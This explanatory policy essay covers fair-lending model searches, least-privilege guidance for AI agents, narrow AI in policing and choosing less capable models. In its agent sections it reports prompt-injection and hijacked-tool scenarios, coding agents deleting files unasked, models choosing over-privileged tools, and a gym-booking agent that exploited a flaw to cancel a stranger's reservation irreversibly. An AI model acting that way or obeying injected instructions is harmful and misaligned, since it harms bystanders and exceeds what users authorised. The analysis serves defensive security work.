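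The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and looked for alternatives if the ratio was below 0.90. Only the ratio for Black applicants was below that level, and the public reports don't give the exact figure.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the search. The monitor's software retrained the model on many subsets of its existing input variables and with different training settings, then measured each new model's accuracy and its effect on each group. The monitor would not recommend a model that created a serious new disparity for another group, which guards against one kind of risk shifting.

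Most of the candidates were too inaccurate or did too little to reduce the disparity. The monitor concentrated on two, which it compared with Upstart's existing model:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every tested group to at least 0.90. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions were correct, although the monitor knew they weren't. Upstart would have gained directly from either alternative because it earns a fee on each loan. But the banks and investors would have borne any losses and might then have taken their money elsewhere.

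To decide how much extra error was acceptable, the monitor looked at how much the existing model's score varied with the test data. It typically varied by about 10 points either way. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative within the same range should also meet its needs. Model 2 fell within the range, but Model 4 didn't. Upstart had replaced its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended the method for future models instead of recommending Model 2.

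### How much accuracy loss is too much?

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the 10-point tolerance. It said its business depends on giving lenders and investors the most accurate predictions possible. It also preferred to test the two models on the same borrowers and measure the difference between them directly.

In the example, 42 defaults could easily have been 36 or 48 by chance, so by the monitor's reasoning 43 is close enough. But models X and Y would make most of the same loans, and luck with those loans affects both models equally. Upstart's direct comparison removes that shared luck, so it is a better test of whether one model is really worse. It doesn't show whether the difference is big enough to matter, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

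The monitor had some evidence that small differences in accuracy between models may not last. It trained one model to resemble Upstart's and another to reduce the disparity. On loans from the same period as the training data, the second model's error score was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, just after that period, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of five subsets. However, the monitor had used data from after 2018 to choose the second model's variables, which may have affected the result.

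The monitor's tolerance is also somewhat arbitrary. It was 10 points when the monitor split the data into five parts for testing, but would have been about five points with the 15 parts that Upstart uses. Model 2 would only just have passed with that narrower tolerance. A lender with an erratic model would also get a wider tolerance than one with a stable model, which seems the wrong way round.

Some lenders accept a less discriminatory alternative with a 5% lower accuracy score if they would keep using a model whose score had dropped by that much. This rule seems fairer because a lender can hardly call a loss of accuracy intolerable if it tolerates the same loss when fairness isn't at stake.

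The tolerance for lost accuracy works as a feasibility clause. If it is zero, a lender can reject almost every alternative, because it has already tuned its existing model to score as well as possible. The monitor warned that even an elaborate search could then become "window-dressing". The result also depends on how accuracy is measured. Upstart's error score combined the risk of default with the risk of early repayment, which also costs investors money. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at predicting default alone.

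The two sides never agreed on a tolerance. Upstart offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not validate that claim, according to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*.

### Proposals for a duty to search

Black and colleagues think the law should make firms look for alternatives before they use a model that affects access to credit, jobs or housing. The Upstart monitor needed almost two years to find an alternative even with the company's help, and a rejected applicant would have far fewer resources. Under their proposal, a firm could not justify a discriminatory model in court without showing that it had reasonably searched for alternatives. If it had found a less discriminatory model and rejected it, it would have to explain why its business needed the one it chose.

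Developers already train many models and compare their accuracy, so measuring each model's disparity as well may add little work. A refinery, by contrast, has to pay engineers to study each alternative. An automated search is also easier to check than the Richmond refinery's review, because an outsider with the same data can repeat the search. But to measure the disparity, the firm must know or estimate each applicant's race and sex, and protect that information.

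A search can also produce misleading results. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and then everyone who applied later. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity on the new ones, but it would be useless to a lender. Ordinary models can also fit past data too closely, and the more models a firm tries, the more likely it is that the best one did well by chance. A firm can reduce this problem by setting aside some data for a final test. A court usually can't, because both sides may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that the court must also judge whether the proposed model is reasonable.

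Lenders also don't know whether the people they rejected would have repaid. If model Y approves 30 people whom model X turned down, the lender's records can't show how those loans would have gone. The Upstart monitor had the same problem. A lender could find out by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject, but it would lose money on some of them.

Critics of the duty object that a search could go on forever. Laufer and colleagues show that finding a model with less disparity and no loss of performance can be computationally intractable in general, but they argue that this is unlikely to prevent useful searches in practice. Hays and colleagues offer a rule for stopping. Let c be the cost of training one more model, and b the value of reducing the gap in approval rates by one percentage point. The firm can stop when:

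expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ c / b

Their method estimates an upper limit for the left-hand side from the models trained so far. In tests on credit and housing data, the expected gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and sooner in several cases.

It is hard to choose b, the dollar value of each percentage point. If training a model costs $200 and the firm values a point at $100,000, it should continue until the expected gain is below 0.002 points. If it values a point at $1,000, it can stop at 0.2 points. A firm that chooses b can set it low enough to justify a very short search, so a regulator would probably have to set it.

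The rule also covers only the kind of search the firm has chosen. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, argues that firms should compare families of models as well as versions of one model. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the best option may not be a model.

The housing association could quickly and cheaply run several large and small models on 2,000 old emails and compare how often each one missed an urgent repair. But it couldn't test a web form this way, because tenants would describe their problems differently on a form. The old emails also wouldn't show what an agent might do with access to tenants' files.

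*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The starting assumption is that none does, and rejecting it requires evidence, so a shortage of data favours the lender.

### Rudin's proposals for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed a different comparison, between interpretable and opaque models, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A person can follow how an interpretable model reaches its answer. For example, it might add up points for income, debts and missed payments. An opaque model is too complicated to follow, or its owner keeps it secret.

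Rudin suggested that firms introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. A stricter version would ban the opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performed equally well. Reporting alone would require a firm to analyze the alternatives but not to adopt one. The firm would have to give a figure, which is harder to fudge than a checklist, but it could still make its opaque model look better by putting little effort into the interpretable one.

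Later evidence on the accuracy gap is mixed. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven types of interpretable model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets, the kind of data lenders mostly use, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced an opaque model that clearly beat earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. The gap probably varies between lenders, which is a good reason to make each one report its own figures. For text such as tenants' emails, large opaque models usually have a much bigger accuracy advantage.

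### The law in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules, guidance and enforcement. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on fair lending, declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact (CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*). Its new rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, removed wording that had been in the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the change.

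The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The housing department, HUD, has proposed removing its disparate-impact regulation, and NCLC (2026) asked it to withdraw the proposal.

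Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the CFPB's rule doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015, and HUD can't overturn the decision by repealing a regulation. The CFPB's change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans like those Upstart arranges. State laws also remain in force, most notably in New Jersey, whose civil-rights agency adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025.

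The courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the credit law, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to stop the changes in the CFPB's rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

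## Security guidance on AI agents: give them the least access

A lender can compare two credit models by their scores, because a score is all they produce. An AI agent also acts, so the harm it can do depends on which files, accounts and tools it can reach. The security rule of least privilege limits that harm. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who wrote in 1975 that every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also wanted lack of access to be the default, so that someone has to justify each permission, much as a company has to justify using a chemical on the EU's authorisation list.

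Organisations rarely applied the rule task by task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that they assigned permissions by job role, because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An accounts clerk may be able to open every invoice, even on a day when they need only one.

### Why agents strain the rule

A payroll program does the same thing every month, so its developer can list in advance what it needs. An agent chooses its own steps, and a general-purpose agent may get a different kind of task every hour. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them broad access from the start.

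In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that can send money. It needs that power when its user wants to refund someone, but not when the user wants a summary of their inbox. A fixed list of permissions has to allow payments in both cases or in neither.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code. A common type of access key lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs only two read-only tools. A narrower key would be enough for that task, but the next task might be to repair the code, which would need a different key. A user who gets tired of swapping keys will probably hand over the broad one.

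Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). For example, an agent that needs to phone a patient might find the number in the patient's medical record or in old emails, and each source exposes information that the other doesn't. The paper recommends showing such alternatives to whoever approves the access, which would be a safer-alternatives analysis on a very small scale.

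### The six-agency guidance

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published joint guidance on agents. It groups the risks into five categories:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs. A calendar bot might see everyone's meetings instead of only its user's.
- Design and configuration: the system is badly set up. It might check an agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
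- Behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. If its goal is to keep a computer running, it might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structure: an error or a break-in spreads from one connected agent or tool to others.
- Accountability: after a wrong payment, nobody can tell which of several agents caused it.

In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and can then use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

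The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, only the access its task requires, and credentials that expire when the task is done. The system should check permissions at every request, and agents should not be able to change their own permissions. A person should approve actions that could do serious damage or are hard to reverse. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

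The guidance also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Whether a task qualifies can depend on what the agent can access. The housing association's repairs agent would probably fail this test if it could open tenants' whole files, but it might pass if it could see only the information needed to book a repair.

The agencies' suggestion to consider other solutions, including cutting low-value work, amounts to a voluntary safer-alternatives analysis. It goes further than the chemical-plant rules in one respect, because under those rules plants mostly consider how to do their work more safely, not whether the work is worth doing. For example, an organisation that wants an agent to chase people for a form might find that it doesn't need the form.

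But this is only advice, the weakest of the five strengths of duty, and it takes up one sentence in the introduction, while the recommended controls fill about ten pages. A security team could follow those controls carefully and still end up with a secure agent doing a job that nobody needed.

### Access, autonomy and capability

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the main security risks of agents. OWASP is a project best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software. The list includes a principle called "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The principle also means not using an agent where ordinary software would do.

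Least privilege and least agency limit different things, and an organisation can limit a third as well:

- Access is the data, accounts and tools that an agent can use.
- Autonomy is how much it can do before a person has to approve.
- Capability is what it can work out and carry out with the access it has.

A simple program that deletes old files every night has a lot of access and autonomy but almost no capability. An agent that drafts changes to a company's accounts for a manager to approve may have plenty of access and capability but little autonomy. Preferring narrow systems mainly limits capability.

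A capable agent with too much access can do damage even when nobody attacks it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested four coding agents on harmless tasks. It attributes the risk to authorisation rather than capability, because users rarely list which actions are off-limits. When asked to tidy up in one task, three of the four agents deleted an old configuration file.

Requiring approval limits autonomy only if people read the requests. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That doesn't prove the users were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers better evidence from a study of 113 people without professional software backgrounds. When participants could write their own rules for an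 agent, they mostly told it to ask them each time. Someone had approved most of the overreach that went ahead.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also recommends restricting every permission to the minimum, but warns that highly capable systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. If so, an organisation's limits on access may not last unless it also limits capability.

### An agent that books appointments

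Suppose a dental clinic wants software to deal with appointment requests. It could choose between three designs:

| Design | What it can do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with full access | Read and change the whole diary, open patient records, and read and send the clinic's email | It cancels one patient's appointment to make room for another, sends records to the wrong person, or follows an attacker's instructions in an email |
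| Agent with task-limited access | Read the patient's request, see free slots without other patients' names, book one slot and reply to that patient | It books the wrong day or treatment, or misses a description of an emergency |
| Fixed script | Show free slots on a web form and book the one the patient picks | A patient with a serious infection picks a routine slot in three weeks, or needs something the form doesn't offer |

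The agent with full access can make every mistake the task-limited one can, and it can also harm patients who never contacted it. An attacker might still trick the task-limited agent, but could achieve little beyond a false booking. The clinic would need to cap the number of bookings, or an attacker could fill the diary with false ones.

The script is the most predictable, but it leaves patients to judge how urgent their problem is. The clinic could reduce this risk shifting by putting an emergency phone number at the top of the form. If many patients ignored the number, the task-limited agent might be safer than the script.

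### The gym-booking incident

In August 2026, an AI agent in Australia removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. According to the cyber-security organisation AUSCERT (2026), a technology professional was running the agent on Anthropic's Claude model through a platform called OpenClaw. The user had asked it to book a class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reserved places much further ahead than the gym allowed.

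Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. Android Authority reports that the agent tested the system, found it could cancel other people's reservations, and removed the person who was first on the list, which moved Andrew up to third. The agent couldn't undo the change when he asked it to.

After ABC News reported the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked it to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal through a loophole that conflicts with what its user intended. The agency advised people to review and approve their agents' actions, particularly those that could affect other users. It also told organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly.

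Booking a gym class looks like the sort of low-risk, non-sensitive task that the six agencies recommend for agents, and the agent doesn't seem to have had special permissions. But ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that the booking software lacked adequate authorisation checks, so giving the agent access only to Andrew's own account might not have been enough. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause a system to do, which here was more than the gym had intended.

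Other limits could have prevented the removal. If the agent had been limited to the gym's ordinary booking form, it couldn't have cancelled a stranger's place. If it had needed approval for each change, Andrew could have refused. A fixed script would have left him in fourth place. Andrew could have chosen any of these, but the person who lost their place had no say, just as a refinery's neighbours have no say in which chemicals it uses.

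### How much access agents hold and use

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found that software connecting agents to other programs through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), frequently had excessive privileges. The problem is older than AI agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub.

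Agents also often choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three limited tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job, but the limited tools could fail with temporary errors such as a lost connection. Six models used a powerful tool before trying every limited one in more than 30% of tasks, and three did so in less than 10%. Failures made this more likely. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool first in only five tasks, but switched to one after trying two limited tools in 35 tasks.

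*FORTIS* (2026) describes one way a model can use more access than it needs even when no error occurs. When asked to change several records, the model may choose a tool that can change them all at once, although it could have used a single-record tool several times.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the 544 tasks with eight models. They labelled each tool with its level of privilege and told the models to prefer the lowest. With both the label and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. But for five of the eight models, this share stayed below a third under every arrangement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it usually tried each limited tool once and then stopped, so it completed only about 20% of tasks when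 it had neither the label nor the instruction.

Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates have probably changed. The wide differences between models still suggest that a deployer shouldn't assume its agent will choose the least powerful tool.

### What limits cost

Limits can also stop legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on the same 89 tasks, with and without restrictions based on those that companies commonly use. The strictest setting removed administrator rights, allowed only approved internet addresses and made most of the file system read-only. Every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

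Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest setting, which can account for at most 7.9 percentage points of any agent's drop in success rate. The worst-affected agent therefore lost roughly ten points on tasks that were still possible. Removing administrator rights alone cut GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 71.9% to 56.6%, and adding the other restrictions lowered it only to 53.9%.

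These figures probably overstate how much access limits would hinder an agent in a well-planned deployment. The agents learned of each limit only when an action failed, and the original tasks came from a test that did not restrict what agents could do. An organisation could tell its agent about the limits in advance and choose tasks that can be done within them.

Other results vary widely. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) reports that task performance fell by an average of 9.33%. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 83.7% of harmless tasks with only its built-in defence. It completed 62.5% under a policy that tracked where data came from, and 33.2% under one that labelled information by its trustworthiness and confidentiality.

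Limits seem to interfere less with an agent's work when they fit the task. Tiffany and colleagues' system uses a separate model to write rules for each task before the agent reads any outside material. With these rules, agents stayed within a few percentage points of their unrestricted success rate. Even if an attacker fully controlled the agent, the rules blocked 93–95% of attacks in one set of tests and 62–85% in another with longer tasks. *SkillScope* (2026) found that removing unnecessary actions altogether caused many legitimate tasks to fail, but all 249 tasks still worked when the software allowed those actions only for tasks that needed them.

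But a person or model has to write the rules correctly. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites tests in which leading models had to set permissions in advance and withheld some access the task needed while granting some it didn't.

The dental clinic would have to weigh these drawbacks too. If tighter limits left staff to handle 90 of every 1,000 requests, at five minutes each, the work would take seven and a half hours. That may be worth it to prevent cancelled appointments and leaked records.

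### Inherent safety or an add-on safeguard?

Restricting an agent's access can look like inherent safety because it reduces what the agent can reach, much as a plant reduces its stock of chlorine. If the clinic never gives the agent a credential for opening patient records, the agent can't misuse that credential, no matter how it reasons or who tricks it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* makes this argument and predicts that the protection will hold as agents become more capable.

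Restricted access can also look like an add-on safeguard. The records still exist, the model is as capable as before, and software has to keep the two apart by blocking the wrong requests. The gym's software failed to do that. Tiffany and colleagues' system likewise protects users only if every action passes through its checks and the agent can't bypass them.

Both descriptions can be right, because "restricted access" covers several measures. Withholding a credential comes closest to inherent safety. A program that examines each action and blocks the bad ones is an active safeguard. An instruction to prefer the least powerful tool is procedural, and the tests on 544 tasks show how often models fail to follow it. A legal rule should treat these measures separately, or it will repeat New Jersey's mistake with leak detectors.

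The clinic could make its design even safer by giving the agent a copy of the list of free slots and no connection to the diary or the records. A simple separate program would enter each booking. The agent then couldn't cancel anyone's appointment or open anyone's file, even if it found a flaw in the diary software. The copy might be slightly out of date, so two patients could occasionally ask for the same slot, and the booking program would have to turn one of them away.

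## A proposal to prefer narrow AI in policing

The dental clinic can restrict what its agent can reach and still run it on a very capable model. Another way to reduce the hazard is to choose a system that can do less. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) propose that police forces prefer a narrow system wherever they could build one, and document why when they use a general-purpose model instead.

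### Why narrow systems are easier to check

Suppose a police force wants software to find reports of domestic abuse among the crime reports that people submit online. A narrow system would learn from old reports that officers have already labelled. Relins and Birks argue that the work of building such a system makes the main safety questions answerable:

- Accuracy: the developers have to define a correct answer in advance, so they can count errors.
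- Bias: they can compare error rates between ethnic groups, or between men and women.
- Explanation: they can change parts of the input and see which ones affect the result.
- Accountability: the system produces only a score or a category, so it is clear where the officer's own judgement begins.

Findings from one police force are also useful to others with the same task. Because narrow systems are slow and expensive to build, there are few enough of them for regulators to keep up.

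General-purpose models remove these conditions. An officer can ask one to summarise each report and assess the danger. There is no single correct summary to compare the result with, and a summary can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence is true. Bias may show up only in the wording, for example if the model describes one ethnic group as "aggressive" and another as "distressed". The model can also give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Each new use requires only a prompt, so uses can multiply faster than anyone can examine them.

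Relins and Birks don't think the usual safeguards solve this. Outside experts have no agreed criteria for judging a model's work in policing. An officer who checks a summary properly has to read the original report, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save. Limiting the model to low-stakes tasks doesn't help much either, because a supervisor may later rely on a routine summary to decide whether a child needs protection.

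The case for narrow systems needs some qualification, because developers can only measure errors against the labels they have. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, arrest records reflect surveillance and detection as well as offending, so a model that predicts arrests accurately may still poorly predict who is dangerous. Relins and Birks accept that narrow AI has a troubled record in criminal justice.

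Relins and Birks's case against general-purpose models is strongest for open-ended writing. If a police force only asks a general-purpose model whether a report mentions domestic abuse, yes or no, it can test the model on the same labelled reports as a narrow system and compare errors between groups. Relins and Birks would still class this as general-purpose AI, because they classify a system by its underlying model and not by how a supplier has packaged it. They have some reason to do so, since an update could change the model's behaviour, and someone could hide instructions to the model in a report. But the force could still measure the model's errors, so the kind of output seems to matter at least as much as the kind of model.

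### The preference and the pause

Under the proposed preference, a police force should use a narrow tool if one could do the job and the force has the data, methods and expertise to build it. This goes further than New Jersey's rule, which lets a chemical plant reject even a feasible alternative.

Relins and Birks expect that a narrow tool will often not be viable, because the data doesn't exist, the task is too new or development would cost too much. The cost exception is broad, because a prompt costs almost nothing to write and almost any development budget looks excessive by comparison. For a fair comparison, the police force would have to include the cost of testing the general-purpose model and having officers check its work.

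Relins and Birks also call for police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to test them on specific policing tasks and have enough results. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence was sufficient. During the pause, a force that couldn't build a narrow tool for a task would have to do that task without AI, however well it documented its reasons. For operational work, the preference for narrow AI would therefore matter mainly after the pause ended.

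One can accept the preference and reject the pause, because the preference requires only that narrow tools are easier to check, while the pause depends on the stronger claim that nobody can yet check general-purpose models well enough. Relins and Birks add that forces will find it hard to withdraw a model once staff depend on it, which is a good reason to test early. But a pause could do harm too, for example if urgent reports sit unread in a backlog that a model could have sorted.

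### Similar rules elsewhere

Under the least-capable-sufficient rule, a deployer should use the least capable system that does the task well enough. This rule covers more choices than the policing proposal. Relins and Birks would put a small general-purpose model in the same class as a large one, whereas under this rule a deployer should choose the small one if both are good enough.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a voluntary standard that member states adopted in November 2021, comes close to the rule. It says that organisations should justify both using AI and their choice of method, that the method should be "appropriate and proportional" to a legitimate aim, and that AI processes shouldn't exceed what is necessary for that aim. A strict reading of "necessary" would rule out a large model wherever a small one would do, but a large model with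 large benefits could still count as proportional.

British guidance is looser. The UK Government's *AI Playbook Posters* tell civil servants to select "the most appropriate technology or model" and to be open to AI, but don't tell them to start with the simplest option. Officials may also not know what the options are. CDDO (2025), a UK government digital office, found that some civil servants associate AI mainly with generative tools such as chatbots. Officials who haven't heard of narrow classifiers are unlikely to consider using one.

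### Deciding what is good enough

A deployer can make "well enough" more precise by fixing the task and the required performance before looking at any products. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) sets out a way to do this for AI agents, although its aim is to save energy, money and time, not to reduce hazards. The deployer first excludes any model that breaks a firm constraint, such as a data-protection rule. It then sets the minimum quality, the number of attempts allowed and the required probability of completing the task.

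In the simplest version, a task has L steps, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. With up to K attempts, the probability of completing the task is:

1 − (1 − p^L)^K

Suppose the housing association's repairs agent must read the email, look up the address, choose a category, book a contractor and reply. A small model gets each of these five steps right 95% of the time and a large one 99%. On a single attempt, the small model completes 77% of tasks and the large one 95%. If the association requires a 90% completion rate, only the large model passes. If it allows three attempts, the small model reaches 99% and passes too.

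Extra attempts help only if someone notices the failure and can undo it. The association can correct a booking with the wrong contractor, but it may not find out in time that the agent filed a gas leak under "heating". It therefore needs a separate, much stricter limit on missed emergencies.

It can then test the web form, the fixed rules, the narrow program, the small model and the large model in that order, and stop at the first one that passes. *AgentFloor* (2026) used a similar approach to find the smallest downloadable model that could reliably do tool-use tasks of increasing difficulty. Models with at most 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, were enough for the easiest tasks. No model tested reliably reached 60% on the hardest tasks without extra help.

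If nothing passes, the association doesn't have to look for a more capable model. Siraj and Barbati suggest redesigning the task, for example by having a person check each step that can't be undone. Mukundan and colleagues would narrow the permitted use to what the evidence supports. The association could let the small model handle reports of dripping taps and send everything else to staff.

### How a buyer can rig the specification

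A buyer who already wants the most capable model can write requirements that only that model meets. If the association demanded a 97% completion rate on the first attempt, a model would have to get each step right 99.4% of the time, and neither model in the example would qualify. The association could also combine several jobs into one 20-step task, on which the small model would succeed 36% of the time and the large one 82%.

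A police force could ask for a written assessment of each report when it only needs a yes or no. That would exclude every narrow classifier before testing began, much as a US agency can exclude alternatives by how it defines a project's purpose.

The test can also favour one candidate. In *AgentFloor*, doubling the number of steps allowed raised the success rate by 33 percentage points, but the whole effect came from one task, which needed about eight tool calls and had a limit of ten steps. Sample size also matters if passing requires evidence that a model's true success rate is probably above 90%. A model that gets 930 out of 1,000 emails right would pass, but one that gets 93 out of 100 right would not, because the smaller sample leaves too much uncertainty. A short test therefore favours models with success rates far above the minimum.

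Even a minimum capability requirement set honestly may have little effect if the buyer gives extra marks for exceeding it. The most capable model can then win even though several simpler systems met the requirement.

Publishing the requirements and the test method before inviting bids would make most of these tricks easier to spot. The buyer should also have to justify each figure against current performance. If housing staff now sort 92% of repairs correctly, a 97% requirement needs an explanation. One possible reason is that software can repeat a single flaw in thousands of cases.

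### Is a less capable model safer?

An obvious objection to the rule is that a more capable model may make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, and its larger Sonnet 5.5 offer a current comparison. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) and Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

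| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Office-type work, GDPval-AA score | 1,620 | 1,840 |
| Office-type work, AA-Briefcase score | 1,578 | 1,824 |
| Multi-stage cyber operations completed | 3.3% | 46.1% |
| Malicious computer-use requests refused | About 82.6% | Fewer |
| Resistance to hidden instructions, Gray Swan test | Lower | Higher |

The previous Haiku scored 735 and 614 on the two office tests, so the new one has closed about 80% of the gap to Sonnet 5.5. But Sonnet completed 14 times as many of the cyber operations as the new Haiku, and the still larger Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%. Anthropic ran the cyber tests with its cybersecurity safeguards off, so the results indicate what each model could do if those safeguards failed. This is similar to the hazard of a chlorine tank, which is the harm the chlorine could do if it escaped. An organisation that chooses Haiku for routine paperwork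 loses some quality but avoids most of the hacking ability.

The results on manipulation are less favourable to the small model. Haiku mostly resisted hidden instructions as well as Anthropic's larger models did when attackers adapted their methods to it. But it did worse than they did on the Gray Swan test, mainly when operating a graphical interface.

Larger models don't consistently behave better or worse than smaller ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison, although it also helped most with legitimate security work. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports that this small model compared well with two larger ones on many measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. But Anthropic found that the mid-sized Sonnet 5 was less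 well aligned than the company's more capable recent models.

The best reply to the objection is that the specification should include accuracy and resistance to manipulation. If the small model misses too many emergencies or is too easy to trick, it isn't sufficient, and the rule allows the large one. This reply doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to specify. A tenant might write three paragraphs about a broken cupboard and mention in passing that the boiler makes them dizzy. A more capable model is probably more likely to recognise this as a sign of carbon monoxide poisoning. The association can add that email to its test, but it can't foresee every such case.

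The safeguards on a more capable model can also interfere with ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company uses broader filters because of the model's stronger cyber abilities, which means some harmless requests are blocked. Anthropic released the small Haiku 4.5 under a lighter safety standard than two larger models because the small model posed only limited risks of helping people make weapons.

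A small organisation has little reason to choose between the two models on cost. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) lists the price as $0.10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $0.50 per million written, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. If the association's agent handled 3,000 emails a month, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 200 for each, it would cost about 90 cents a month, or $9 at ten times the price.

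On long tasks, a small model can also use more resources than a large one because it fails more often. In Siraj and Barbati's tests, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per completed 20-step task as one with 27 billion. But on 100-step tasks, a model with 1.7 billion used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion.

### Capability is not one quantity

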